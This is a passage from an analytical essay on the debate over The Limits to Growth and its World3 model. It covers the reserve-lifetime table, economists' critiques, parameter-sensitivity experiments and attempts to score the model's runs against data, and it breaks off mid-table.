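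On this reading, the runs can fairly be tested on whether growth ends, roughly when, and in what order industry, food and population start to decline. The general claim that growth will stop within a century cannot be proved wrong before about 2072. The standard run can be tested earlier, but the accuracy of its dates depends on its estimate of resources. If industry did not start to decline around 2015, that would be evidence against the standard run but not against BAU2.

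### The table of reserve lifetimes

Critics most often say the book predicted that minerals would run out, or that civilisation would collapse, by the year 2000. Much of the confusion comes from a table in the second chapter that is unrelated to any run of World3. For each of nineteen minerals and fuels, Meadows and colleagues calculated three lifetimes. The first assumes constant use, the second assumes that use grows at the average rate the US Bureau of Mines projected, and the third assumes the same growth but with reserves five times as large. A selection follows.

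| Resource | Years at constant use | Years with growing use | Years with growing use and five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Mercury | 13 | 13 | 41 |
| Silver | 16 | 13 | 42 |
| Zinc | 23 | 18 | 50 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Tungsten | 40 | 28 | 72 |
| Aluminium | 100 | 31 | 55 |
| Iron | 240 | 93 | 173 |
| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 154 |
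| Coal | 2,300 | 111 | 150 |

Counting from 1970, ten of the nineteen resources run out by 2000 if use grows and nobody finds any more. With five times the reserves, only gold runs out by then, in 1999.

Known reserves are the deposits that companies have already found and can mine at a profit. The Earth contains more, and known reserves usually increase as companies explore. The column for growing use therefore shows what would happen if exploration stopped in 1970, which nobody expected. The last column is also an illustration, since five is a round number and not an estimate for any particular metal.

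Meadows and colleagues warn below the table that actual availability depends on much more than these simple indices can express. They then give a more realistic example, using a separate model of chromium that includes prices, better mining methods and substitutes. In that model the price eventually rises, users switch to other metals, and mining almost stops after 125 years, with about 5 per cent of the ore still in the ground. That differs considerably from both figures in the table, 420 years and 95 years.

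But the book's wording also makes it easy to read the figures as forecasts, as critics did. Meadows and colleagues describe the figures for growing use as the "probable lifetime" of each resource if growth continues, and write that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at the then-current rate of growth. Readers who took this for a forecast were careless in overlooking the condition that growth continues, but they were not dishonest.

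The table plays almost no part in World3, which has a single resource stock. The team refers to it only to show that a 250-year supply is a generous assumption, since only chromium and coal in the table would last longer than that at constant use.

### The claim that the book predicted collapse by 2000

The New York Times review is an early example of the confusion. In their summary of the standard run, Passell, Roberts and Ross write that world reserves of silver, tungsten, mercury and other vital materials "are exhausted within 40 years". World3 does not track silver, tungsten or mercury individually. The figure fits the table's column for constant use, in which tungsten lasts 40 years and silver and mercury run out sooner. The reviewers seem to have combined the table with the run. In the run, about 70 per cent of all resources are still left in 2000.

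The reviewers did not claim that the book predicted a collapse by 2000, since they dated the fall in income to around 2020. Turner accuses them of claiming that it predicted the depletion of many resources by about 1990, but the review gives no such date. He correctly faults them for saying that all simulations with the model end in collapse, since SW does not. That claim also contradicts their own report of the team's view that halting growth would avoid collapse.

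The stronger claim apparently came later. Turner relies on Ugo Bardi's history of the controversy, *The Limits to Growth Revisited* (2011), which traces the claim to "Dr. Doom", a 1989 Forbes article by Ronald Bailey. The Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg then helped spread it. According to Turner, Lomborg's 2001 book used the lifetimes for growing use and ignored those for fivefold reserves.

From there the claim spread to people who weren't trying to discredit the book. Turner found it in educational material and in a 2002 United Nations Environment Programme report, which said *The Limits to Growth* had concluded that the world would collapse by 2000. One book on sustainable development reported a prediction that humanity and most other life would die out by about 2195. The runs stop in 2100, and the worst of them show a steep fall in population, not extinction.

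Turner and Bardi are right that the book did not predict collapse by 2000. Every run in Turner's comparison shows the world economy still growing in that year. The closest the book comes is a warning of a "desperate land shortage" before 2000 if population growth and the amount of farmland needed per person stay the same, but Meadows and colleagues add that each doubling of yields would postpone this by about 30 years. They also quote an official report that silver, tin and uranium might be in short supply by the turn of the century.

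*The Limits to Growth* forecast a population of around 7 billion in 2000 unless deaths rose sharply, because most of the future parents were already alive. This is the book's only plain forecast for that year, and it did not come from World3. The actual population was 6.1 billion, roughly what the model's standard run gives.

Turner's defence of the table is less convincing. Turner says that the book clearly attributes the statement about exhaustion within 40 years to the US Bureau of Mines, but the Bureau supplied the reserves and growth rates, and the notes to the table show that the team calculated the lifetimes itself. The column that Lomborg left out, which assumes five times the reserves, also fails as a forecast. It has gold, mercury, silver, copper, natural gas, petroleum and zinc all running out by 2020, and companies still produce all of them. The better defence is that the lifetimes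 were never forecasts, because they leave out the new discoveries, higher prices and substitutes that the team described a few pages later.

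## Economists' objections to the model's assumptions, and the replies

Some critics misread *The Limits to Growth*, but several economists objected to assumptions that World3 does make. The central objection came from an economist at MIT, where the model was built. In *Is the End of the World at Hand?*, Solow (1973) argued that collapse follows almost directly from three assumptions: resources and the environment's capacity to absorb waste are finite, the economy uses them up ever faster, and nothing gradually slows that use as they run low. Minerals and the environment's capacity are finite, so the dispute is about whether their use must keep growing and whether anything would slow it in time.

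### Prices

Solow and another American economist, Carl Kaysen, thought prices would slow the depletion of resources. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises. Buyers use less of it or switch to something else, and companies look for substitutes and better methods, so use falls well before the material runs out. Herrington, in *Update to limits to growth*, counts both men among the critics who considered World3's lack of such a mechanism a fatal flaw.

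World3's rising extraction costs reproduce only some of the effects of higher prices. For example, more expensive copper never leads a factory in the model to use less copper for the same output.

In practice, buyers do respond to higher prices. American oil use grew roughly in step with the economy until 1973. After the price rises of the 1970s, according to Macmillan's *Natural Resources and Growth, Revisited*, consumers turned to smaller and more efficient cars, and industry worked much harder to cut its energy bills. However, an essay in The New York Review of Books, written soon after the first oil shock, called stabilising forces such as the price mechanism "less than dependable". Both could be right, since people take years to replace cars and machinery.

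Solow also compared resources with labour. Output per worker rises steadily, and he saw no reason why output per tonne of coal or pound of vanadium should not do the same, in which case collapse would no longer be inevitable. But resource productivity has to rise fast enough, because resource use grows at the growth rate of output minus that of resource productivity. If output grows by 4 per cent a year and resource productivity by 2 per cent, World3's 250-year stock lasts 90 years, compared with 60 if productivity does not grow. For the stock to last for ever, use has to shrink by at least 0.4 per cent a year, so productivity has to grow by at least 4.4 per cent. Solow himself noted that American output per barrel of oil was about the same in 1970 as in 1951.

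*Denial, Then and Now* (2015) answers Solow with an argument from the nineteenth-century economist Stanley Jevons, who thought that using coal more efficiently would increase its consumption, because cheaper products attract more buyers. This is a good objection to relying on efficiency alone, but it is weaker when people save a resource because its price is high, since the high price also discourages the extra consumption.

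Meadows and colleagues replied that the curves in World3 already included such responses. Cassen and Cointe (2022), in *From The Limits to Growth to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Pathways*, quote the team's statement that it built technological change "into each relationship". The resource curve, for example, comes from actual steel and copper use, so it includes whatever savings companies had already made.

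But those savings date from a time when materials were getting cheaper. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who criticised the world models for two decades, later compiled the prices in *Lethal Model 2* (1992) and found that American coal and petroleum prices fell by a factor of 5 to 6.5 relative to wages between 1880 and 1970. A curve drawn from such a period can't show much about how industry responds when materials become scarce.

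But the same prices are not evidence against World3 either, because in the model, too, extraction costs have not begun to rise by 1970. Much of the fall also reflects rising wages. A factor of five over a century is 1.6 per cent a year, about as fast as output per head grew in the industrial countries, so fuel probably did not become much cheaper relative to other goods.

Prices work less well for pollution, as the economists themselves said. Solow wrote that factories and drivers pollute too much because they can dump their waste without paying for the damage. He wanted governments to charge them for it, and cited an estimate that an active clean-up would cost about 2 per cent of American national output a year by 2000, compared with 1 per cent in 1970. This forecast was reasonable, since official figures in Nordhaus's paper put the cost at 2.1 per cent in 1990 and projected 2.6 to 2.8 per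 cent for 2000. But these figures cover ordinary air and water pollution, not carbon dioxide.

Spodek, in *Finally, a critic of Limits to Growth who may have actually read*, reprints Solow's discussion of pollution and objects that some pollution violates people's rights, so a market that allows it is coercive rather than free. That is a reason to forbid such pollution, but it does not affect the estimate of what a clean-up costs. Herrington makes a more practical reply, that taxes still do not cover the full social cost of pollution and depletion, and that indirect subsidies to fossil fuels amount to 6.4 per cent of world output. Solow would hardly have disagreed, since he wanted governments to act because markets would not. But nearly fifty years after he described the remedy, governments had applied only part of it.

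The price objection therefore counts heavily against the standard run, in which the world runs short of minerals and fuels that people own and sell, but much less against BAU2, in which pollution causes the collapse.

### Technical progress

*Models of Doom*, edited by Cole, Freeman, Jahoda and Pavitt (1973), was the most detailed early critique. The editors belonged to a science policy research group at the University of Sussex, which was the first group to get the technical documentation of the world models. They argued that population and capital in World3 grow exponentially while the limits stay fixed, so the model's structure guarantees that growth will eventually pass the limits. In reality, they argued, technology also keeps improving and moves the limits outward. According to Cassen and Cointe, the group attributed the models' tendency to overshoot to how they represent capital, which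 leaves no room for flexible responses to new circumstances. Marie Jahoda wrote that the model needed "an extra variable – man".

*The geo-politics of resilience* quotes Mahbub ul Haq, a Pakistani development economist, who found it odd to assume, in an age of dramatic technical progress, that such progress could not continue. The article also describes Friedrich Hayek's attack on world models in his 1974 Nobel lecture. Hayek thought the models credited scientists with perfect information and ignored the new things that free people in markets might do.

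The Sussex group also suspected that the MIT team had left out adaptation for political reasons, which would not make the model wrong even if true. In its reply, the team divided technologies into those already in use, those that were feasible but not adopted, and those not yet feasible. It left out the last kind entirely, explaining that it did not want to stake the future on inventions that nobody had made and whose side effects nobody could assess. This is a sensible rule for planning, but it biases a forecast, since a century without any new inventions is very unlikely.

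The team's main answer is that it did test optimistic assumptions about technology, and Herrington repeats this answer. In the comprehensive technology run, growth still ends in collapse.

However, the improvements in that run happen only once. After 35 years, industrial growth of 4 per cent a year would cancel out the run's fourfold cut in pollution per unit of output. If pollution per unit also fell by 4 per cent every year, total pollution would never rise. The run shows that a single large improvement would not be enough, but the Sussex group was asking about continuing improvement. When the team assumed stronger progress in the 2004 version of the run, the outcome was milder. Herrington describes it as a decline caused by the rising cost of technology, without a collapse.

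The critics' argument holds only if technical progress is fast enough and of the right kind. In an interview in Oltmans's *On Growth* (1974), Nordhaus said that output per unit of all inputs had risen by 1.5 to 3 per cent a year for a century, but admitted that nobody could say for sure what rate would keep the system viable. General productivity is also a poor guide to pollution, because a machine that lets one worker do the job of two raises productivity even if it emits just as much smoke.

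### "Measurement without data"

Nordhaus had published his first attack, *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*, in 1973. It criticized World2, which had 43 variables and 22 non-linear relationships. He wrote that none of them came from "actual data or empirical studies". His main example was population. He plotted figures for several countries against their income and added a curve that he presented as Forrester's assumption, which fit the figures poorly. In the interview with Oltmans, he said that almost every empirical study had found that population growth declines with affluence, whereas in Forrester's model it rises.

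*World Dynamics* gives the equations needed to check this. The base rates are 4 per cent of the population a year for births and 2.8 per cent for deaths. Table functions adjust both rates for the material standard of living, food, crowding and pollution. The following table shows the effect of changing only the standard of living, with the other adjustments left neutral.

| Standard of living (1970 = 1) | Births per 100 people | Deaths per 100 people | Population growth per year |
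|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 | −0.6% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.8 | +1.2% |
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.0 | +1.4% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 | +1.5% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.4 | +1.4% |

In the model, births fall as people become richer, but deaths fall at least as fast until the standard of living reaches about three times its 1970 level. Population growth therefore rises at first and then stays at around 1.4 per cent a year, which doubles the population every 50 years. Nordhaus described this part of the model correctly.

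Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had compared one relationship from the model with data that reflect many influences at once. When they ran the whole model, birth rates fell as income rose, much as in the real data. Ugo Bardi, in Resilience's *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (2018), takes this as proof that Nordhaus had misunderstood the method.

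This is a good reply to the claim that the model contradicts the data, but Nordhaus had still found a real fault. If the standard of living doubles while crowding rises by half and pollution reaches five times its 1970 level, the same equations show births falling to 3.1 per 100 people, deaths rising to 2.4, and growth slowing to 0.7 per cent. Population growth in World2 slows because of crowding and pollution, not wealth, and in a rich, clean and uncrowded world it would hardly slow at all. A model that matches past birth rates for the wrong reason can still give the wrong forecast.

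Nordhaus told Oltmans that he thought the Meadows model, World3, made the same assumption as Forrester's about how income affects family size. He was mistaken, because people in World3 want fewer children as they become richer.

The wider charge that the models had no data behind them is also weaker for World3 than for World2. In 1992 Nordhaus acknowledged that the team seemed to have matched some equations, such as those for population, to available data, and he praised its careful documentation. This is consistent with his 1973 paper, which was about World2, though Bardi calls it backtracking. Nordhaus still objected that nobody had estimated World3's equations statistically. The objection matters most for the curves with the least evidence, especially those for the damage from extreme pollution and the steep rise in extraction costs.

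One objection was to Forrester's refusal to derive his equations from past data. Bardi compares Forrester to Newton, who proposed a law of gravity and then checked it against the motions of the planets. But Newton's law made precise predictions that astronomers could test within a few years, which a world model does not. *The World Model Controversy* (2005) concludes that the two sides disagreed about principles and values as well as facts and theories, which may explain why the replies changed so few minds.

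### How much would limits slow growth?

Nordhaus returned to the subject in 1992, when the team published *Beyond the Limits*. He called the new model "Lethal Model 2" because he thought it had the same plot as the old one. This time, though, he tried to work out how much resource limits would slow growth. He began with a standard economic formula for output:

output = technology × labour^0.6 × resources^0.1 × land^0.1 × capital^0.2

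The exponents are roughly each input's share of income. Suppose the amount of land is fixed, capital grows in step with output, population grows by 1 per cent a year, and the world uses 0.5 per cent of its remaining resources each year. Output per head then rises only if technology improves faster than

0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year

The first term reflects more people having to share the same land and a dwindling supply of resources. The second is the direct effect of resources running down. Without technical progress, output per head falls by about 0.3 per cent a year. With progress of 1 per cent a year, it rises by about 0.9 per cent a year. That rate of progress is the low end of the historical range Nordhaus gives for developed countries.

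The result depends on how easily other inputs can replace resources. In this formula, halving the supply of resources reduces output by only 7 per cent, and cutting it by 90 per cent reduces output by 21 per cent. That may be plausible for one metal, but it is hard to believe for all minerals and fuels together. Solow acknowledged this condition in 1974, writing that the world can "get along without natural resources" if substitution is very easy (quoted in Fix, 2020, *Can the World Get Along Without Natural Resources?*).

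Nordhaus did not hide this either. He listed four "lethal conditions", under any of which growth would end if technology did not improve:

- Industry cannot do without a resource that is running out.
- Farming cannot do without land, of which there is a fixed amount.
- Population grows whenever incomes rise, until people are back at subsistence.
- Pollution rises in proportion to output and becomes catastrophic above some threshold.

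He accepted that markets would not help in such a case, because a price system "can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it". Whether any of the conditions holds is an empirical question. He said critics would have gone too far if they had called the pessimistic scenario impossible.

The pollution condition differs from the others because only cleaner technology can remove it. Nordhaus gave carbon dioxide as an example. If doubling its concentration were catastrophic, and emissions per unit of output could not fall, the world economy could never grow more than about a quarter beyond its size at the time. He added that nobody had shown these assumptions to be realistic.

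He then estimated the effect of each limit up to 2050 by comparing expected growth with growth in a world where resources stayed as plentiful as in 1980.

| Source of the slowdown | World output lost in 2050 | Growth lost per year, 1980–2050 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy fuels | 10.3% | 0.155 |
| Other minerals | 2.0% | 0.029 |
| Land | 3.6% | 0.052 |
| Greenhouse warming | 2.0% | 0.029 |
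| Local pollution | 3.0% | 0.044 |
| All together | 19.4% | 0.309 |

Growth in output per head would fall from 1.6 to 1.29 per cent a year. Over seventy years, people would become about 2.4 times as rich instead of three times. That is a substantial loss, but far milder than the standard run, in which industrial output per head falls for decades.

Nordhaus called the figures "extremely tentative". They apply mainly to rich countries and leave out tropical deforestation and other ecological damage. The energy figure, half of the total, comes from a model he had built in the 1970s. More importantly, his method adds up separate, gradual costs, so it cannot show whether delays and shortages that make one another worse would cause collapse, as they do in World3. His estimate is good evidence that individual limits need not be ruinous, but much weaker evidence about several limits at once.

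Robert Stavins, one of two economists who commented on the paper when it appeared, agreed with Nordhaus about minerals but thought that overshoot and collapse made sense for some living resources. His examples were the blue whale and the passenger pigeon. Below a certain number, whales may be too scattered to find mates, so the population keeps shrinking even after hunting stops. The passenger pigeon died out although hunters never shot every bird. Anyone may catch fish in the open sea, whereas minerals have owners and prices. Stavins also reported that many kinds of pollution rise with income in poor countries and fall with it in rich ones, but that carbon dioxide had so far kept rising.

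The other commentator, Martin Weitzman, found the conclusions convincing but thought that Nordhaus had probably underestimated the cost of pollution. Where clean-up spending achieves little, a society may do better to produce less, and clean-up budgets don't include that loss. He calculated that the true cost could be two or three times the spending. This would not reverse Nordhaus's result, since doubling or tripling the figure for local pollution adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Weitzman also expected a modest slowdown, but with a wider margin of error. He noted that economists had believed in limits to growth a century earlier, and wondered whether they might change their minds again.

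Weitzman later estimated in *Pricing the Limits to Growth from Minerals Depletion* that the finite supply of minerals costs the world about 1 per cent of its consumption a year. He compared the actual world with one that could extract minerals for ever at current rates and costs. Both economists therefore put the cost of scarce minerals and fuels far below what World3 implies, but both assume that the economy adjusts smoothly.

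### The appeal of simulation

Forrester attributed the models' persuasiveness to their open assumptions, which he thought made them better than the mental models everyone already uses. Ben Recht (2026) disagrees, arguing in *Limits to Simulated Growth* that people trust interactive simulations more than they should. He draws on the historian Kevin Baker, who holds that knobs and switches make a simulated world feel real because people can play out different futures in it. Recht thinks Forrester overlooked that his simulations also gave policymakers new mental models, which could be just as wrong as the old ones.

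This fits the members of the Club of Rome who went to MIT to look at World2 better than it fits the public. Readers of *The Limits to Growth* could not adjust the model themselves and had only printed graphs and the prestige of a computer to go on, which Nordhaus and the New York Times reviewers complained about. Population in the standard run does not start to fall until about 2030, so it is too early to say, as Recht does, that the doom in the book "did not play out".

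Recht sees the same temptation in using language models in place of survey respondents. Because the models do well on some prediction tasks and produce an answer to any question, researchers may come to believe that they can study human behaviour without talking to people.

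## Experiments on the model: how much the result depends on its numbers

Economists argued over whether World3's assumptions were reasonable. Since 1972, researchers have also changed assumptions in World2 and World3 and rerun the models to see how far the outcome moves. Changing only the numbers in the equations mostly affects when the collapse comes and how high the peak is before it. Changing the equations themselves, especially to let technology keep improving, can remove the collapse.

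### The team's own tests

Meadows and colleagues tested World3 by hand, changing a number or a curve and looking at the new graph. According to Turner, they found in their 1974 technical report that reasonable errors in the main parameters do not alter the general outcome. *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019) describes the same pattern in the 1972 runs, which kept roughly the shape of the standard run unless the team made a particular kind of drastic change.

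The resource stock shows why moderate errors in the model's numbers often change its results little. If use grows 4 per cent a year, the model's stock lasts 60 years. A stock 10 per cent larger lasts 62 years, and one ten times as large lasts 115.

The team also tried different versions of the curve that sets the share of capital that resource extraction needs. Turner repeated this test in 2014 to see whether better methods of extracting shale oil and other unconventional fuels could prevent the collapse. He let extraction's share of capital fall slightly from its current level and kept it low until only about 10 per cent of the resources were left. Industry then paused around 2015, started growing again and dropped rapidly around 2030. Population peaked a little higher than in the standard run, began to fall around 2035, and fell faster and further. Because extraction needed less capital,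 industry had used up more of the resources before extraction's share of capital rose.

So a large change to the most important curve in the standard run delayed the collapse by only one or two decades. But in Turner's version, as in the original, extraction takes all the capital once the resource stock is gone, and industry can never do without those resources. The test shows that reducing the capital needed for extraction does not prevent the collapse on its own, but the effect of substitutes or steadily rising efficiency remains untested here.

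### Adding continuous progress

Robert Boyd tried something closer to that in *World Dynamics: A Note*, published in Science in 1972. He added a steadily growing technology variable to World2, which increased food production and reduced the resources and pollution needed to sustain a given standard of living. He also made births fall further as people became richer. Population then levelled off at a high standard of living, without a collapse. Boyd needed the change to births as well as the technology, because with Forrester's own curves even a rich and clean world would eventually fill up with people.

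His experiment shows that World2 cannot settle the dispute between optimists and pessimists about technology, because the outcome depends on whose assumptions it uses. It is not evidence that technology will advance like this, since he assumed that it would. Hecox cites another example from the same month, in which Oerlemans, Tellings and de Vries added social feedback to the model and found some "hope for the future". He reports that critics who substituted "equally plausible" assumptions in World3 also reached considerably different conclusions.

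*Models of Doom*, by a group at Sussex, reran the world models with usable resources and pollution control growing by a steady percentage every year. This postponed the collapse indefinitely.

Technology can delay the collapse beyond the end of the model's runs even if it improves more slowly than the economy grows. Suppose the economy grows by 4 per cent a year and the limit starts at four times the economy's size. The economy reaches the limit in 35 years if the limit is fixed, in 69 years if technology raises it by 2 per cent a year, and in 139 years if technology raises it by 3 per cent. Counting from 1970, 139 years ends in 2109, but the model's runs stop in 2100, so the collapse would not appear on the graph.

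Of these experiments, this one most weakens the claim that growth must end in collapse whatever happens to technology. It does not show how fast technology will improve, or whether pollution control can keep improving at the same rate once the cheap measures are in place.

The same group ran the model backwards from its starting date to see whether it would reproduce earlier history, and it did not. Turner replies that a model does not have to run backwards to run forwards properly. He is right, as the farming sector shows. Farm inputs last two years on average, so an error in their starting value shrinks quickly when the model runs forwards and grows just as quickly when it runs backwards. Over 20 years in reverse, an error of 0.1 per cent grows by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and ends up 22 times as large as the true value. A fairer test against history would start the model earlier,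 say in 1850, and run it forwards.

### Changes of 10 per cent

Vermeulen and De Jongh (1976), in *Parameter sensitivity of the Limits to Growth world model*, kept the equations unchanged and altered each parameter by a small percentage to find the most influential ones. They then changed several of these together by 10 per cent. Three of these are in the industrial sector: the capital needed per dollar of output, the average life of capital, and the share of output that people consume.

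Vermeulen and De Jongh reported that changing just three parameters by 10 per cent in 1975 averts the collapse of population. Turner dates the change to 1970, which makes little difference. In one version, factories needed 10 per cent more capital for the same output, capital wore out 10 per cent sooner, and consumption took 47.3 per cent of output instead of 43. Vermeulen and De Jongh also tried the opposite changes, and varied family size and the length of women's fertile years enough to raise or lower births by about a fifth.

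These small changes have a large effect because industrial capital grows by the difference between two larger rates, investment of 11.7 per cent a year and wear of 7.1 per cent. A modest change in either rate can greatly alter that growth.

| Parameter changed by 10 per cent | Growth of capital if the change slows industry | Growth of capital if the change speeds it up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% a year | 4.6% a year |
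| Capital needed per dollar of output | 3.5% | 5.9% |
| Share of output consumed | 3.2% | 5.9% |
| Average life of capital | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| All three | 1.5% | 8.0% |

If resources stayed plentiful, capital would grow sixfold in 40 years with the original numbers. It would almost double with the slower set and grow 22-fold with the faster set.

De Jongh published a further analysis in 1978. Austin and Cottler ran tests of the same kind in 1977 and argued that a model's output is of "little practical interest" if small variations in the inputs change it this much.

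In 2013 Turner repeated the three-parameter change and looked at industrial output per head as well as population. He found that output per head stayed flat for decades and then declined, so the change only delayed the collapse. This is to be expected from the table. World population was growing by about 2 per cent a year, and industry that grows by 1.5 per cent can barely keep up with it. Slower growth also makes resources last longer. A supply that would last 250 years at constant use lasts 104 years if use grows by 1.5 per cent a year, compared with 55 years at 4.6 per cent. The collapse therefore moves towards the end of the century, and a graph that stops in 2100 may show little of it.

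Turner adds that the critics had unknowingly recreated part of the stabilized world run, in which society restrains material consumption. He is only half right, because output per head is flat in both runs but for different reasons. In the stabilized world run people choose to limit industry, whereas in the critics' run industry stagnates because its machines are less productive and wear out sooner. Nobody in 1970 could have measured these parameters to within 10 per cent for the whole world. Vermeulen and De Jongh were therefore right that the model's dates and peaks are fragile, even if Turner is right that the collapse still occurred in their test.

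### Varying everything at once

Testing a few parameters does not show what happens when all of them are somewhat wrong. Heath and colleagues rewrote World3 in a modern programming language, checked that it reproduced the published standard run, and ran it a million times, each time drawing every parameter at random from a range around its original value. Where they could, they based the width of the range on the scatter in the team's own data. Where data were too sparse, they chose standard deviations that they admit are essentially arbitrary: 15 to 20 per cent for a parameter that rested on intuition or one source, 10 to 15 per cent for two or three sources, and 5 to 10 per cent for more.

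The runs produce very different numbers. The table gives each variable's largest standard deviation, a measure of how far runs typically lie from the average, as a percentage of the variable's 1970 value in the standard run.

| Variable | Largest standard deviation (% of 1970 value) | When |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent pollution | 360 | 2030 to 2060 |
| Industrial output per head | 54 | About 2000 |
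| Population | 43 | About 2070 |
| Death rate | 41 | 2040 |
| Food per head | 25 | Fairly steady |
| Resources remaining | 20 | About 2020 |
| Birth rate | 16 | Fairly steady |

For population, 43 per cent is about 1.5 billion people, and the model's standard run peaks at about 7 billion. In 2030 the middle half of the runs spans 1.5 billion people and the middle 90 per cent spans 3.76 billion. Some runs peak above 10 billion. The average population across the runs is well below that of the standard run, so the published curve is on the high side of what the model produces.

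The shapes of the curves differ much less. Heath and colleagues report that more than 95 per cent of the runs have curves of nearly the same shape. Of 100 population curves they plotted, two rise slowly throughout the run. In rare runs, population and resources avoid a downturn without any change of policy.

This is good evidence that the collapse in World3 does not depend on a particular choice of numbers. It is weaker evidence about the real world, because all million runs share the same equations. When Heath and colleagues varied a table function, they moved the whole curve up or down, so the extraction curve stayed flat at first and steep later. They also point out that World3 has no explicit sector for renewable resources, which makes a collapse "nearly guaranteed". Boyd and the Sussex group changed the kind of assumption that this study held fixed.

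The spread could be too wide because Heath and colleagues kept runs that contradict the historical record, although they thought there were too few extreme ones to matter. It could also be too narrow because they assumed that errors in different parameters are independent. If the team had been too optimistic about several related parameters at once, the errors would add up instead of partly cancelling.

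Wang and Zhi (2025), in *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics*, doubt that such a complex model can project very long-term trends, and note that the problem is worst in chaotic systems, where tiny initial differences grow until the paths have nothing in common. World3 does not seem to behave like that. In the million runs, the spread of population stops widening after about 2030, and the spreads of resources and industrial output shrink again because both variables head towards zero in most runs. The narrow spreads late in the century therefore show that most runs end in collapse, but the runs still differ in how and when they get there.

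### Which numbers matter most

*Validity and robustness of system dynamics global models* (Du Plessix, 2021) uses two methods to find the most influential parameters. One of them, the Morris method, starts from a random setting of all the parameters, changes one parameter by a fixed step and records how much the output changes. It repeats this from many random settings. A parameter is influential if the average change is large. If the change varies a lot between settings, the parameter's effect is nonlinear or depends on the values of the other parameters.

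The Sobol method measures what share of the variation in the output comes from each parameter:

share = variance of the average output for each value of the parameter / total variance of the output

For example, if fixing family size reduced the variance of population by a quarter on average, family size's share would be 25 per cent. A second index also counts the effects a parameter has only in combination with others.

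Du Plessix lists seven influential parameters by sector:

- Population: desired family size and life expectancy.
- Capital: the average life of industrial capital, the share of output consumed, and the capital needed per dollar of output.
- Agriculture: the fraction of land harvested.
- Pollution: the delay before pollution does harm.

Vermeulen and De Jongh had identified all of these parameters except the pollution delay as sensitive 45 years earlier, so the old and new methods largely agree about where the model is sensitive. Neither list includes the starting stock of resources, the subject of much of the public argument. The growth rate affects the date of depletion much more than a moderate error in the stock does.

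*Analysing the validity and robustness of the iconic World 3 global model* (Jochaud Du Plessix, Fenet and Longaretti, 2021), a conference paper from the same project, nevertheless states that early studies reached some incorrect conclusions because they treated the parameters too generically. Changing each parameter by the same 10 per cent ignores how well its value is known. That change may be far too large for the length of women's fertile years, which biology largely fixes, and far too small for the harm from pollution.

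Du Plessix also examined which feedback loops drive the model at each stage, partly by switching loops off. In the capital and resource sectors, growth comes from reinvesting industrial output, and decline comes from a lack of resources, which leaves less to invest. Food supply drives deaths, and land degradation drives food production in the long term. She concluded that Meadows and colleagues had explained their model's behaviour correctly. Her result counters the suspicion, sometimes held by critics, that nobody could know why such a complicated set of equations behaved as it did, but it does not show whether the world works the same way.

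### The dispute between Turner and Castro

Turner argued in 2012 that the close match between the standard run and the data suggested a collapse might be near. Rodrigo Castro replied in the same journal that such arguments are "premature when based on simulation models". He based this largely on World3's sensitivity to its parameters. If small changes to them produce a different forecast, the model's agreement with the data so far cannot establish that the next part of its forecast is right.

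Turner answered that the match with later data disproves the charge, because "if the model was over-sensitive it should not successfully forecast outcomes". He argued that the team had calibrated World3 as a whole against the years 1900 to 1970, so population, food, resources and the other outputs all had to look reasonable at the same time. This requirement narrowed the combinations of numbers that would work, even though it made no single number more certain.

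Edmonds and Gershenson (2013), in *Modelling Complexity for Policy*, take the work of Vermeulen and De Jongh to mean that the World3 team had to "tune" some sensitive parameters to get the published results. Tuning a model to past data is acceptable, but the resulting fit to those data shouldn't be counted as independent support for the model. Dennis Meadows came close to counting it that way when, according to Creative Computing's *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (1976), he defended the pollution equations by saying that the model fits the trends from 1900 to 1970. Pollution did so little harm in the model before 1970 that almost any damage curve would have fitted those trends.

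Turner's point about calibration is sound for the parameters that control growth. If the team had used the slower set of industrial parameters from 1900 onwards, capital in 1970 would have been about an eighth as large, and the error would have been obvious. The years after 1970, which the team could not use for tuning, are an even better test. By 2010 the slower set would have given less than a third of the capital that the original set gives.

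The model's match with later data does not show that it is insensitive to its numbers. A sensitive model can match the data if its numbers are about right, even if slightly different numbers would have made it miss. The match is evidence that the team chose its numbers well for the decades of growth. Heath and colleagues add that an ordinary exponential curve would also fit population and industrial output so far.

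The numbers that end growth in the model cannot yet be checked against the data. When Turner changed the extraction curve, his altered run fit the record up to 2010 as well as the standard run did, yet industry starts to decline in about 2015 in one run and keeps going until about 2030 in the other. Castro was therefore right that the match with the data could not show that a collapse was imminent, and he would have been right even if World3 were not sensitive to small errors.

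## Studies that scored the runs against data, 1970 to 2019

Two researchers have tried to measure how closely World3 has matched the data, which is a separate question from what the match proves. In *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008), Turner, who worked at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, compared three of the 1972 runs with data up to 2000. He later extended the comparison to 2010. Herrington compared four runs of World3-03 with the data available in 2019, first in a Harvard master's thesis that Turner supervised and then in a journal article.

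Turner and Herrington both found that the model followed most of the trends fairly well. Turner found that the standard run, in which resource shortages cause a collapse, came closest, but Herrington found that BAU2 and the comprehensive technology run (CT) fitted better.

### Three measures of fit

Both researchers used the same three measures. The value gap compares the model with the data in the last year of the series. The rate gap compares how fast the two were changing at that point, which Herrington works out from the last five years:

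value gap = (model − data) / data

rate gap = (change in model − change in data) / change in data

The third measure is the normalized root mean square deviation, or NRMSD, which covers the whole period in five-year steps:

NRMSD = √(average of (model − data)²) / average of data

Suppose that a model and the data start level at 100 and then drift apart.

| Year | Data | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
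| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 108 | 110 | 2 |
| 10 | 114 | 121 | 7 |
| 15 | 118 | 133 | 15 |

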